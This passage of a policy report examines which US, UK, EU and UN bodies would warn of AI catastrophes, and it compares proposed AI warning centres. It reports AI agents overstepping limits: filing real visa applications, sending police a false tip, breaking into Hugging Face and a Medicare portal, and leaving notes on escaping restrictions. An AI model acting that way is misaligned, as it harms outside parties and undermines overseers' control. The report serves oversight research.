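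Those relationships could help officials learn of a danger, since an official who talks to a company every week may hear about a strange test result early. But the official's main job there is to obtain the company's models. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11* makes agency heads accountable for protecting Americans' privacy when their agencies use AI. Neither the Congressional Research Service nor Government Executive describes a similar assignment of responsibility for warning of a catastrophe.

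### The testing centre that stopped publishing

The Commerce Department's specialist centre for testing AI models is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until recently. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which had earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to major new models before and after release. Executive Order 14409 lists NIST only as a body to consult and does not mention the centre.

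The centre is small and has had trouble keeping a leader. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, puts its funding at $10 million a year. In April, a new director lost the job within days, and the next one resigned after a few months. The head of NIST has been acting director since. By August the centre had stopped publishing its reports on how safely models performed, and members of Congress were asking why.

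It is also unclear whom the staff answer to. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) summarises an October news report that revealed a plan to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, then the national cyber director. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISSI officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

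Moving closer to the president could give the centre more attention and perhaps more money, and its test results would reach the president more directly. Critics worry that the White House could tone down findings that embarrass the industry. That worry is more serious now that findings are no longer published, because outside experts can't compare them with what officials later say.

The informality seems a worse problem than the move. If a tester finds something alarming and the White House office ignores it, the commerce secretary can reasonably say that the report went to the White House, and the White House can say that the centre is part of Commerce. In February 1941, Admiral Kimmel asked Washington to settle this kind of doubt about who had to keep him informed.

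### Clayton's jobs and his task force

Jay Clayton, who became Director of National Intelligence in August, also leads the Super Intelligence Force and is known as the AI czar. Trump announced the task force on 4 October to "ensure that America continues to lead the World" in AI (ABC News, *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force*, 2026). It reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Xinhua's *Trump announces new federal task force to coordinate AI efforts* (2026).

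The other co-chairs run the Federal Trade Commission, the Office of Personnel Management and the Pentagon's research and engineering. Their job also includes reconciling Cabinet members who disagree fiercely about AI, according to *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026).

The force first acted after a report from Anthropic. During a test, one of Anthropic's models was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. Hoefer (2026) recounts in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that when the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it. The model filed one incomplete visa application in May and 19 in August, none of which the department processed. Another Anthropic model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder.

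Anthropic discovered these incidents in late September and told the State Department on 8 October and the task force the next day. The task force then announced that AI companies must disclose incidents immediately and that this was "not optional". But Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, noted that the statement did not make clear how the government would enforce the rule or punish a company that broke it. The statement also did not define an incident, so an employee who had seen an agent try and fail to get past a restriction could not have used it to decide whether to report the attempt.

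The White House's AI task force held its first meeting on 15 October. Gold had already reported doubts about the announcement in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (2026). The members adopted a charter (Gold, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, 2026) and set up protocols, several committees and a study of AI's risks (Reuters, *US’s AI task force sets path for study and reviews*, 2026). They put Emil Michael, the Pentagon co-chair, in charge of designing a process for companies to report incidents. The next day, NIST, the NSA and CISA published voluntary advice on preparing for and responding to incidents.

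The Super Intelligence Force's 120 days end on 1 February 2027 if counted from Trump's announcement, or on 12 February if counted from its first meeting (Stan 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). If the force uses that time to decide which federal office is responsible for which danger, it will have dealt with the main weakness of the present arrangements.

The companies' commitments come from a voluntary accord they signed at the White House on 29 September. On 3 December the co-chairs and company leaders agreed on deadlines for four of its goals. One goal is for companies to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). Because the accord isn't binding, it can't make a company pass on what its auditors find.

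In November Trump also made Clayton acting national cyber director. Clayton will serve until the Senate confirms Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, whom Trump chose to replace Cairncross. Isenstadt and Curi (2026), in *DNI Jay Clayton to double as acting cyber chief*, report that Davies will advise him in the meantime. The post also gives Clayton a role under the June order, because the NSA and the Treasury have to consult the national cyber director about covered models and the clearinghouse. If CAISSI's officials still report to the national cyber director, he now supervises them too.

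### How much of the job each office has

| Office | Access to evidence | Power to ask for more | Duty to warn | Route to someone who can act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSA | Models that companies volunteer; foreign intelligence | None over AI companies under the June order | Must decide which models count as covered | The defense secretary; White House officials it consults |
| CISA | Attacks on civilian government networks | Over civilian agencies, not AI companies | Must strengthen cyber defences | Can order civilian agencies to act |
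| Treasury | Software flaws that companies choose to share | None under the June order | Must coordinate repairs | Companies that can install the repairs |
| FBI, ODNI and others under NSPM-11 | Contacts in AI companies; intelligence on foreign thieves | Mostly depends on cooperation, though the FBI can investigate crimes | Some must help protect models from theft | Their own chiefs and the White House |
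| CAISSI | Models that companies agree to share | None; testing is voluntary | Tests models, but has stopped publishing results | The Commerce Department and, informally, the White House |
| Clayton and his task force | Intelligence from 18 agencies; companies' incident reports | Demands reports, with no stated penalty | Must coordinate policy and study the risks | The president and his chief of staff |

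Clayton comes closest to being responsible for warning of an AI catastrophe, mainly because he has a route to the president. That was the only thing the staff lacked in the opening example of the failed AI office. But for much of the evidence, Clayton depends on what companies choose to tell him.

The June order does not give any office a duty to tell the president that a model has become dangerous. The NSA could find that a model had crossed the threshold, share the result with the developer, and comply fully with the order without telling the president. The National Security Act of 1947 didn't assign that kind of duty either. A 2015 intelligence directive required agencies to warn people whom someone intended to kill, seriously injure or kidnap, but it seems a poor fit for a model that nobody intends to use as a weapon.

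### The alert and the suspension in June

In June 2026, the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States, issued a general alert about AI-enabled cyberattacks. The same month, the Trump administration ordered Anthropic to take two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, offline until 30 June.

The alert was the easier of the two. A general alert about hacking is strategic warning, and defenders can use it to repair their systems without knowing who will attack. There were also already offices that routinely wrote such alerts. At about the same time, CISA was preparing a binding directive on AI-enabled threats, which would require civilian agencies to act on its advice.

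An order to suspend a model requires the much more specific judgement that this model is too dangerous to leave available today. The Congressional Research Service gives the model's advanced cyber capabilities as the reason. It does not name the office that made the judgement, the tests that office relied on or the legal power it used.

The June order and the briefing don't show who judged the evidence behind the suspension. The order gives nobody the power to take a model offline, and the classified hacking test was not due until 1 August, a month after the suspension ended. Whoever decided to suspend the models was therefore working outside the procedure that the government was still designing.

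This may have been a good decision. Officials had been worried for months about models that find weaknesses in software, and a government that believes a model is dangerous should not wait for committee paperwork before acting. But officials can learn from a false alarm only if they know who made the judgement and which tests it was based on. A suspension can also take a useful tool away from defenders. In late May or early June, Anthropic was extending controlled access to its Mythos model to about 150 more organisations, including some in water, health care and communications.

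The suspension could also discourage companies from volunteering their models. Suppose, for illustration, that a company gains 2 units of benefit from an early government review and loses 30 from a suspension. The company should volunteer only if doing so raises its chance of a suspension by less than about 7 percentage points. The government could encourage volunteering by publishing what leads to a suspension and how a company can get it lifted. It could also require companies to submit their models, which Trump's order avoids.

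### Biological misuse and loss of control

Executive Order 14409 does not mention biology or loss of control. Under the order, only hacking ability makes a model a covered frontier model. The Congressional Research Service sees this as part of a shift from AI safety, which includes making models act on human values, toward protecting AI from outside threats.

The test may still catch some other dangers indirectly. A model that is very good at hacking is often very capable in general, so the government may get early access to many of the models that could help someone make a biological weapon. But the reviewers would not be looking for that danger. A developer could also remove hacking material from a model's training and leave its knowledge of biology intact, which might put the model below the test's threshold.

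A company might find in December that an unreleased model can guide an amateur through the hardest steps of growing a dangerous virus. The Treasury's clearinghouse handles software flaws, and the NSA's test measures hacking. The task force collects reports of incidents, but nothing would have happened yet outside the company's laboratory. CAISSI would probably understand the result best, and the company may contact it voluntarily. CAISSI's staff would then have to decide whether to tell the acting director, the Commerce Department or the White House, and somebody there would have to bring in health officials, whom the order does not mention. ODNI's biosecurity centre might once have helped, but Gabbard scaled it back in 2025.

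Every step of that route depends on someone deciding to help. The company's staff may well report such a discovery, since few people would want to keep it to themselves. But the CIA officers who knew about Mihdhar's visa in January 2000 had no wish to help al-Qaeda, and they still failed to pass the information on in time.

Loss of control is somewhat better covered. The task force took its first action after models did things nobody had told them to do, and it has said it wants to hear about more such incidents, so there is a place to send reports. It is less clear who will study them. One model that files visa applications after a web page fails to load is a nuisance, but the same behaviour in several companies' models could be a strategic warning. Someone would have to compare the cases over months, as the Cold War warning staffs did, but the task force has so far announced committees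 and no analysts to do this work.

The existing cyber offices would also see some losses of control, because an agent that escapes from a test may break into other people's computers. The offices would probably treat this as an intrusion, remove the agent and look for the culprit. Hugging Face did this well in July. But an investigator looking for a criminal may not ask why the model behaved that way or whether the next one will do the same.

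### When Clayton leaves

There is a good case for giving one person several of these jobs. Clayton can compare foreign intelligence with companies' reports and the cyber office's work without asking another chief for permission. He also seems to take the danger seriously, since he called AI "not only an opportunity but a threat" at his confirmation hearing (Lotz and Curi, 2026, *Trump expected to tap DNI Jay Clayton for AI czar*).

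He can't read everything, though. On 18 November he explained computer outages to Congress, and four days later he discussed them on three Sunday television programmes. He also oversees 18 intelligence agencies with a reduced staff. Before 9/11, even the Counterterrorist Center, which covered only terrorism and was formally responsible for warning of it, had little time to think about warning.

The arrangement also makes President Trump the final judge of every warning. He created the task force to keep the United States ahead in AI, and he has called fears that AI threatens humanity a hoax. After the September meeting with AI executives, Clayton said that nobody there should think a pause in American development was a good strategy. He may be right, but a tester whose evidence supported a pause would first have to convince Clayton, who has publicly rejected one, and then Trump, who is even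 more sceptical.

Two of Clayton's three jobs, DNI and national cyber director, exist by law, and he will give up the second when the Senate confirms Davies. No law requires the next DNI to take on his third job, leading the government's work on AI, and Trump could easily end the task force he announced. If Clayton left, his successor as DNI might receive only the intelligence reports, while the companies' incident reports went to Michael at the Pentagon and CAISI's test results went to Kratsios.

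Turnover in these offices is a danger. In 2026, CAISI lost two directors, the DNI changed twice, and the national cyber director left. An official who writes a new reporting rule could easily leave before it reaches a company's staff.

General Smith's reform of the CIA in 1950 depended just as heavily on his personal standing, but it outlasted him because he left behind an office, a staff and a procedure for writing estimates. Michael's reporting process has the best chance of making Clayton's work last too. It would need to send reports to a post that will still exist in two years and require whoever holds it to answer them. Until then, a company that wants to report a danger will mostly depend on knowing which official to call.

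### Britain and the European Union

Britain has put more money into testing. According to the Associated Press, its AI Security Institute has a budget of roughly $80 million a year, about eight times CAISSI's. It shares CAISSI's weakness, because it depends largely on companies' agreement for access to unreleased models. But it still publishes its work, including an account of the July test in which a model attacked a real software project.

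Britain may soon have a clearer route to a decision as well. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced that he would chair a new Cabinet committee on AI, according to the Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (November 2026). The committee can act on a warning only if it receives one, so whether the institute's staff can put a finding on its agenda themselves will probably matter more than which ministers are members.

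The European Union has the strongest legal powers. Under the AI Act, the European Commission, which includes the AI Office, can demand documents from the developers of general-purpose models and test the models itself. It can require a developer to reduce a serious risk and, if necessary, to withdraw the model from the European market. A panel of independent scientists can send the AI Office a formal alert about a particular model. The Commission has also approved a voluntary code under which companies assess the risks of hacking, biological misuse and loss of control, the last two of which Trump's order leaves out.

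The AI Office has much less access to secret intelligence, because the AI Act leaves national security to the member states. A national spy agency that learned of a stolen model would have to decide whether to tell the Office. The Commission's powers also apply mainly to models that companies offer in Europe, and may not cover a model that an American company uses only in its own laboratory.

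## Designs for a national AI warning centre

American researchers proposed an AI warning office two years before the incidents of 2026. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) examines three emergencies: an AI that escapes human control while speeding up AI research, a foreign theft of a model, and a user who gets around a model's safeguards to make a biological weapon. It proposes a government unit that would forecast dangerous abilities, coordinate the departments and alert national security advisers. Officials would learn of dangers through regular interviews with companies' employees, a hotline, and inspectors stationed inside the companies, as in the nuclear industry. In the paper's loss-of-control scenario, some employees are worried but don't know whom to contact. VentureBeat's *Action plan long in the making provides policy guidelines* describes another early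 proposal, for an "AI observatory" that would evaluate threats and share information about them.

Later proposals give more detail on who would attend, what they would see and who would have to respond. Jen Easterly and Rebecca Hersman wrote the two leading ones in the summer of 2026.

### Easterly's weekly council

Easterly, the former head of CISA, set out her plan in an August article that the Oman Observer reprinted. Every week, technical leaders from companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI would meet the government's top intelligence and security officials. They would discuss recent incidents, near misses and new capabilities, including those of Chinese models and of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They would then ask what the most dangerous plausible explanation was, and what the government should do now if it were true.

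Each meeting would produce a classified assessment of the likeliest scenarios, the evidence for and against them, the main gaps in that evidence and concrete steps to take. One senior White House official would receive it and be accountable for what happened next. That official could order more government testing, convene an emergency response or bring the gravest risks to the president.

Easterly based the idea on the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, which she ran at CISA. Technology companies and officials used it to share information about threats. She calls it imperfect, but says it proved that fierce competitors will cooperate on security. She thinks it lacked "cadence and consequence", which the weekly schedule and the White House official would supply.

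The plan's main strength is that it gives warnings a route to someone who can act, which many reformers have neglected. It is weaker on access to information, because council members would depend on what the companies chose to bring. Easterly also doesn't mention a staff to study the evidence between meetings. The Cold War Watch Committee had a full-time staff for most of its existence and still made serious mistakes.

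The council would need no new agency or law, so a president could start it within weeks and end it just as quickly. By contrast, Mahmood (2026), in *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, wants Congress to establish in law the two offices he would have track AI's progress, partly to protect their work when administrations change. These are the Commerce Department's testing centre (CAISI, now CAISSI) and the State Department's Bureau of Emerging Threats. Mahmood was writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports President Trump.

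When Easterly wrote, several White House offices shared responsibility for AI security. Horizon Launchpad's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?* notes that even the vice president's office was involved, though it had no formal task. Jay Clayton has since come closer to being the accountable official she proposed. His task force is supposed to determine the federal government's responsibility for AI, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Political Wire's *New AI Czar Unveils Goals* (2026).

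### Hersman's fusion centre

*Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) proposes a permanent AI Threat Fusion Center with its own secure offices and classified computers. Its staff would include people from AI companies who have security clearances. Hersman, a researcher at GovAI, used to direct the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, the Pentagon's agency for countering weapons of mass destruction.

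Hersman would start with biological risks. Cyberattacks are common, and companies and officials already have ways to share information about them. There is no established channel for biological risks, and much of the relevant intelligence is highly classified. The clearinghouse in Trump's June order handles only software flaws. By 2025, AI models were outperforming 94% of expert virologists on one test, although Hersman points out that the test measured knowledge, not the ability to make a weapon.

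Companies would report suspicious patterns of use, dangerous questions and answers, test results, and signs that foreign groups were targeting them, but would not hand over trade secrets or logs that identified users. In return, the government would tell them which threats were real so they could design better safeguards. The centre's staff would also test models using classified information. Anthropic's work with the National Nuclear Security Administration to assess nuclear risks, which began in early 2024, provides some precedent for this. CSET's *Beyond Corporate Promises* recommends that CAISI and the national laboratories continue similar tests for chemical and biological risks.

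Hersman uses the NCTC as a model because it has legal authority to handle information about Americans and brings several agencies together. But in 2009 the NCTC's analysts had access to most of the evidence about Abdulmutallab and did not think connecting it was mainly their responsibility. Hersman's new centre would transmit warnings in a crisis, but she does not name an official who would have to respond. She also leaves open which department would house the centre.

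### Plans built on existing offices

Rosen and Covino wrote *After Mythos* for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, after Anthropic decided that an early version of Mythos was too dangerous to release publicly. Their plan would make ODNI the federal "fusion point" for AI risks. ODNI would gather secret intelligence, and CAISI would contribute what it learned from companies and tests. ODNI, CAISI and the national cyber director would also write a list of indicators that AI was approaching dangerous thresholds.

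The list would improve on the Cold War ones in one respect, because officials would agree in advance how to respond to particular indicators, for example by tightening export controls. This would save time in a crisis, but someone would still have to judge the whole pattern, and ODNI has lost many of the people who might do that.

*Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a 2025 report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), would put CAISI in charge of coordinating the government's work on AI risks. A working group led by the National Security Council and the White House science office would bring in other agencies and report regularly to Congress. CNAS modelled the group on one for cyberattacks that meets routinely, not only in emergencies.

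OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, published on 2 June 2026, proposes that CAISI should eventually be required to test the most capable models before their release. CAISI could recommend safeguards but could not block a release. The developer would publish the findings and explain how it had responded.

OpenAI has an obvious interest in these rules. If CAISI missed its deadline for any reason, including a lack of staff, the company could release the model without penalty. Outside proposals for CAISI's budget run from $59 million to $100 million a year, many times what it has now, so late tests seem quite likely. Federal law would also override state laws on the same risks. But OpenAI also asks for annual outside audits and opposes giving companies blanket protection from liability, neither of which obviously benefits it.

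OpenAI's plan would require companies to report serious incidents "involving deployed models". About a week before OpenAI published the plan, one of its teams saw agents reach the internet without permission during a test. The proposed rule probably would not have required a report. The plan would also have outside experts assess internal models periodically, but those assessments could come months after an incident.

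| Design | Who takes part | What they examine | What they produce | Who must respond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easterly's council | Companies' technical leaders and senior officials | Incidents, near misses, new capabilities, foreign intelligence | A classified assessment every week | One White House official |
| Hersman's centre | Permanent staff from companies and government | Suspicious use, test findings, secret intelligence | Risk assessments, classified tests, crisis warnings | Nobody named |
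| Rosen and Covino's fusion point | ODNI and CAISI | Secret intelligence, company reports, test results | Threat reports and a list of indicators | Agencies, through responses agreed in advance |
| CNAS's working group | CAISI, two White House offices and other agencies | Voluntary reports and tests, compulsory if those fail | Policy proposals and reports to Congress | The agencies in the group |
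| OpenAI's blueprint | CAISI and outside assessors | Models before release, incidents, the pace of AI-led research | Findings and recommended safeguards | The developer |

### Three reports about one customer

Suppose someone who wants to make a dangerous virus splits the work among three companies' models to avoid attention. The person asks the first model about growing the virus, the second about how suppliers check DNA orders, and the third about used laboratory equipment. Filters at each company flag the account. But each company flags 200 biology accounts a month, and nearly all belong to students, scientists or curious people, so a reviewer at each company sends the customer a caution and takes no further action.

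Easterly's council would put the right people in one room, but most likely nobody would mention any of the three cases. A technical leader with about 50 new flags a week would bring the worst one or two, and none of these three would stand out. If one leader did mention a case, the other two might remember theirs, and the question about the most dangerous explanation would encourage everyone to take the combination seriously. The White House official could then bring in the FBI and health officials within days.

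The staff of Hersman's centre would have time to read more of the flags. They could also compare them with secret intelligence, such as a report that a terrorist group wanted the same virus. But they would struggle to work out which accounts belonged together, because the companies would not send logs that identified users. With 200 flagged accounts at each of the three companies, there are 8 million ways to choose one from each. Even if only five accounts at each company mentioned the virus, there would be 125 possible combinations.

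The companies could solve much of this by turning each customer's payment details into a code that was the same at all three but did not reveal a name. Suppose they have a million customers in common and each flags 200 of them at random every month. The chance that all three would flag the same person in a given month is about 1 in 125,000. Real flags are not random, and a virologist's ordinary work might easily set off all three filters, so a match would justify a closer look but not an arrest. The method would also miss anyone who used a different card at each company.

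The analysts would then need help from someone who could identify the customer. Hersman wants firewalls to stop the use of shared data for "punitive regulatory or law enforcement action". She seems mainly to want to protect companies that report in good faith, but the rule, read strictly, could also keep the customer's details from the FBI. The centre would need a clear exception for people who seemed to be preparing an attack, or its staff could find the match and have no lawful way to use it.

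The two designs would work better together. Hersman's staff could find the match and send it straight to Easterly's official, without waiting for the weekly meeting. The other plans would probably do less in this case. A test before release, as OpenAI proposes, could show that a model was able to explain how to grow the virus, but it could not identify who was asking. Rosen and Covino also propose an emergency council of outside experts, but it would meet only after an incident crossed a severity threshold.

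### Getting companies to report

Companies have good reasons to keep quiet about the risks of their models. According to *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), lawyers reportedly advised one leading developer not to work with the government on tests for chemical, biological and nuclear risks, because of possible liability and regulation. A company that discloses a problem can also look worse than those that stay silent. Anthropic drew criticism for disclosing that its Claude Opus 4 model sometimes tried to report users' misconduct to the police or journalists, though later tests found similar behaviour in other companies' models.

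Export controls also discourage companies from sharing what they find. Hersman explains that a company could face civil or criminal penalties for passing on certain weapons-related findings. Companies that pool information may worry about competition law as well.

An example with invented figures shows how a government could lead a company to report an incident. Suppose the company expects reporting to cost it 15 units in lawsuits and lost business. If it stays silent, there is a 20% chance that the incident will come out anyway and cost it 50. The expected cost of silence is therefore 10, so the company doesn't report. It would report if legal protection cut the cost of reporting to 8, or if whistleblower protection raised the chance of exposure to 40%, which would raise the expected cost of silence to 20.

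Hersman relies on legal protection and points to the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 as a precedent. CNAS wants stronger protection for whistleblowers and a government plan for compulsory reporting if voluntary reporting fails. In 2023, President Biden used the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War, to require reports from AI developers, but President Trump cancelled the requirement in January 2025. The AI Incident Reporting Act, a bill introduced in Congress in June 2026, would make companies disclose significant risks and incidents.

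Protection should probably cover the report but not the conduct it describes. Prosecutors could not use a company's report as evidence against it, but they could still act on what they learned from victims or their own investigation. This would give companies a reason to report without excusing carelessness.

Trump's task force has taken a much harder line. Stan quotes it as telling the companies that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". The task force is co-chaired by the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which can take companies to court, so a company that reports an incident is also informing an agency that could sue it.

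### Keeping the centre independent

A centre that shields companies could end up serving their interests. Hersman wants companies to help govern it, lend it staff and share its costs. An employee on loan from an AI company may hesitate to write a warning that would delay that company's next model, and companies that help pay for the centre could threaten to withdraw their funding.

The government could go further and let the industry supervise itself. Clayton may let industry leaders set up their own organisation for safety and security standards, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026). Six companies signed the White House accord in September: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). If the same few companies wrote the standards and helped run the warning centre, a mistake they all shared could easily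 go unchallenged.

Keeping the companies out altogether would be worse, because they have most of the experts. CNAS found that the best-paid job in the government's 2025 budget for AI evaluation paid $164,000 a year, while OpenAI offered between $200,000 and $370,000, plus shares, for similar work. A reasonable compromise would be to let company staff contribute evidence and criticise drafts, but have only government employees decide whether to issue a warning. Congress could fund the centre, so that no company could cut its budget.

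The White House could also put pressure on the centre. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports similar concerns about CAISSI. Easterly's plan is especially vulnerable because a single official would receive the weekly assessment and could ignore it. Sending a copy to the congressional intelligence committees would increase the risk of leaks, but it would make it harder to hide that the official had ignored a warning.

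### Secrecy and outside scientists

Both leading designs rely heavily on classified material. Hersman accepts that few company employees will get clearance and that those who do will all be American citizens, which excludes many of the people who build AI models. She would give some experts a single secret briefing and produce less secret versions of the centre's reports for everyone else.

A proposal in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* argues that secrecy makes mistakes harder to find in the secret hacking tests under Trump's June order, since no outside party with the right expertise can check them. It suggests bringing in federally funded research centres as independent assessors. These centres can see secret material, and their staff do not work for the agency whose tests they would be checking.

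This would help, although the assessors would still depend on federal money. The government could also publish more without helping an attacker, as long as it kept the details of how to make a virus secret. A report could give the number of models tested, the general method and how often two teams of testers disagreed, which would let outside scientists look for weak reasoning.

### False alarms

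A warning centre could delay useful models for no good reason. When the government suspended Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June, Anthropic objected that the cause was only a narrow "jailbreak", a trick that gets a model to ignore its safeguards. Hersman says the two sides had no agreed facts or procedures and made up the rules as they went. She thinks a permanent centre would make such disputes less arbitrary. That seems likely, because each side would at least know beforehand what evidence the other had.

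None of the five designs gives the warning body itself the power to stop a release. Easterly's official would usually begin by ordering tests, which cost much less than a suspension. Her weekly question carries more risk, because someone who asks every week for the most dangerous plausible explanation will get one every week. If each assessment had a 5% chance of setting off an unnecessary emergency response, the chance of at least one such response in a year would be 93%. Officials would soon learn to discount the assessments.

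The council could reduce this problem by giving each scenario a probability and later checking how often its estimates were right. It should also be free to report that nothing important had changed that week.

### When the model is the danger

Hersman published her plan on 15 July 2026, the day before Hugging Face announced that an AI had attacked it. Her centre would look mainly for dangerous people who use AI. No such person was involved when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, so a search for suspicious customers would have found nothing. AI companies would also have shared their test findings with the centre, but analysts who specialise in biological weapons might not have seen why an improvised message board mattered.

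CNAS's *Washington Can’t Afford to Ignore AI’s Warning Shot* (2026), published six days after OpenAI's announcement, focuses on what models do on their own. It notes that companies face less pressure to disclose an incident that harms no outsiders. One OpenAI employee told TIME that related incidents had been happening "for a while". Reuters reported that an OpenAI agent had left notes, apparently for future versions of itself, on how to escape the company's restrictions. CNAS therefore wants companies to be required to report incidents involving internal models, and the government to evaluate the most powerful ones.

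Easterly's council would handle this danger better than Hersman's centre, because it would discuss near misses and because both incidents that prompted Easterly's article involved models acting against their developers' wishes. Rosen and Covino want CAISI to test for loss of control and negotiate access to internal models. The inspectors that Wasil and colleagues proposed in 2024 might be the most useful addition, since the early signs appear in training and testing records that few people outside a company see.

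Hersman wants her centre to add new subjects quickly, so it could hire people to study models' behaviour. But that work needs much less secrecy than the study of biological weapons. A record of an agent cheating on a test may contain trade secrets but seldom state secrets. An unclassified team at CAISSI might be better placed to handle these cases, since it could hire foreign researchers and show its findings to outside scientists. The fusion centre would still need to see that team's reports, in case a model that had escaped its restrictions could also explain how to make a weapon.

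## International scientific panels and risk observatories for AI

A national warning centre mainly protects its own country, but an AI agent can do damage anywhere with an internet connection. In 2026 one of OpenAI's agents broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that OpenAI waited a month after discovering the breach to tell the Australian government, and then emailed a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised and admitted it should have shared its early findings before finishing its investigation.

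An international body could assess what scientists know about a danger, monitor the danger by collecting data continuously, or send a timely warning to someone who has to respond. A group of scientists who are very good at assessment may have no data less than a month old and no one to warn. People who call for an AI observatory, or for an AI version of the climate panel, sometimes write as if one body would naturally do all three jobs. Two international groups now assess AI's risks and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) monitors incidents, but no worldwide body seems to have the job of warning governments.

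### The UN's scientific panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. The Assembly's resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), gives the panel 40 members, who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. The secretary-general holds an open call and recommends candidates, and the Assembly appoints the members. No country or employer may have more than two members, UN employees cannot serve, and candidates must disclose conflicts of interest. The Inquirer reports that three UN bodies reviewed more than 2,600 candidates for the first panel, whose members' terms began on 12 February 2026.

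The panel must publish one report a year summarizing existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects, and it can add shorter "thematic briefs" when it thinks they are necessary. The resolution requires the annual report to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the panel could tell governments that current tests often miss a dangerous ability, but not that they should ban the models that have it. Military uses of AI are outside its mandate. The panel takes this to exclude chemical and biological misuse to the extent that it concerns the military. A foreign army's theft of a model might therefore also fall outside its work.

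The panel has very little ownership of the job of warning, and no duty to do it. It depends on published research and on what companies choose to disclose, and the resolution doesn't require anyone to answer its questions. Its co-chairs can speak to the General Assembly up to twice a year, and it presents its annual report at a Global Dialogue of governments and other groups that lasts at most two days.

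The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI first met in March 2026 and released a preliminary report on 1 July, after one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online. The panel (2026) concluded that people lack reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous AI systems. It also reported that the United States accounted for 75% of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers, and China for 15%. Most countries, including many rich ones, do not have the experts to assess the most capable models, so they would have to rely on others for a warning.

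The panel also described an "evidence dilemma", in which governments need evidence before they act but may get it too late to use it. It acknowledged gaps in its own knowledge. AI is lowering the expertise needed to make a biological weapon, for instance, but the panel could not say how large the danger is or what would turn it into a deliberate pandemic.

This is broad strategic warning. It is probably more useful to a government with no AI testers of its own than to the US or UK government, whose officials had already heard most of it.

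### The brief on the Hugging Face incident

The panel published its first thematic brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, on 21 September 2026. This was 72 days after OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face's systems, 62 days after OpenAI told the public and 26 days after METR released its investigation. That was quick for a scientific panel, and the brief reached governments about eight months before the next annual report, which is due for the Global Dialogue in May 2027. But a company that wanted to check whether the same agents had entered its own computers needed to know in July.

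The panel worked from the two companies' disclosures, METR's investigation and wider research. These sources overlap because METR's evidence also came from OpenAI. METR's investigators spent a total of six days working on site at OpenAI, according to a summary of METR's post. OpenAI redacted some of what they wrote, though METR said the redactions left out nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions it noted. So the panel could interpret the incident in its brief better than a newspaper could, but it had no independent way to check OpenAI's account.

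The panel's main conclusion was that stopping the agents this time does not show that people could stop more capable ones. In the press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), co-chair Yoshua Bengio named three conditions for loss of control: a goal that conflicts with what people want, the ability to pursue it, and surroundings that allow it. He said all three had now occurred together outside a laboratory. The panel gave no probability or date for a severe loss of control and made no recommendations, but it described how aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity manage similar risks.

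Grabo's test for a warning was whether the decision-maker knows he has been warned. The panel probably met this test better than its mandate requires. It released the brief as world leaders gathered in New York, and two days later Bengio attended a Security Council meeting on AI. But no official had to reply, and a minister who read the brief could reasonably have decided that somebody else should act on it.

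The panel also noted that no single company or country sees enough incidents to recognise every pattern. This is a strong argument for international monitoring, but the panel has neither the staff nor the powers to do it.

### The International AI Safety Report and the OECD's monitor

A similar group predates the panel. In November 2023, governments at a summit at Bletchley Park, England, commissioned a scientific report on the risks of the most capable AI systems. Bengio also chairs that report. Britain's technology department (DSIT) published an interim version, *International scientific report on the safety of advanced AI*, in 2024. The full International AI Safety Report followed in January 2025, before a summit in France, and a second edition came out in February 2026. Two shorter updates appeared between the editions because the field was moving too fast for a yearly report.

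The International AI Safety Report concentrates on risk, while the UN panel also covers schools, farming, jobs and culture. The UN panel has a wider membership and a mandate from every region. Both assess published research, and neither has a duty to warn. They share a chair, and the UN panel cites the safety report in its own report. Agreement between them is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two independent bodies would be.

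The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, comes closer to monitoring. Since 2023 its AI incidents monitor has used software to scan news articles from around the world for incidents, in which AI caused harm, and hazards, in which it plausibly could have. The monitor sorts these cases by type and includes near misses, which most reporting laws do not cover. In 2025 the OECD also published a common form for describing incidents, so that different countries' records could be compared.

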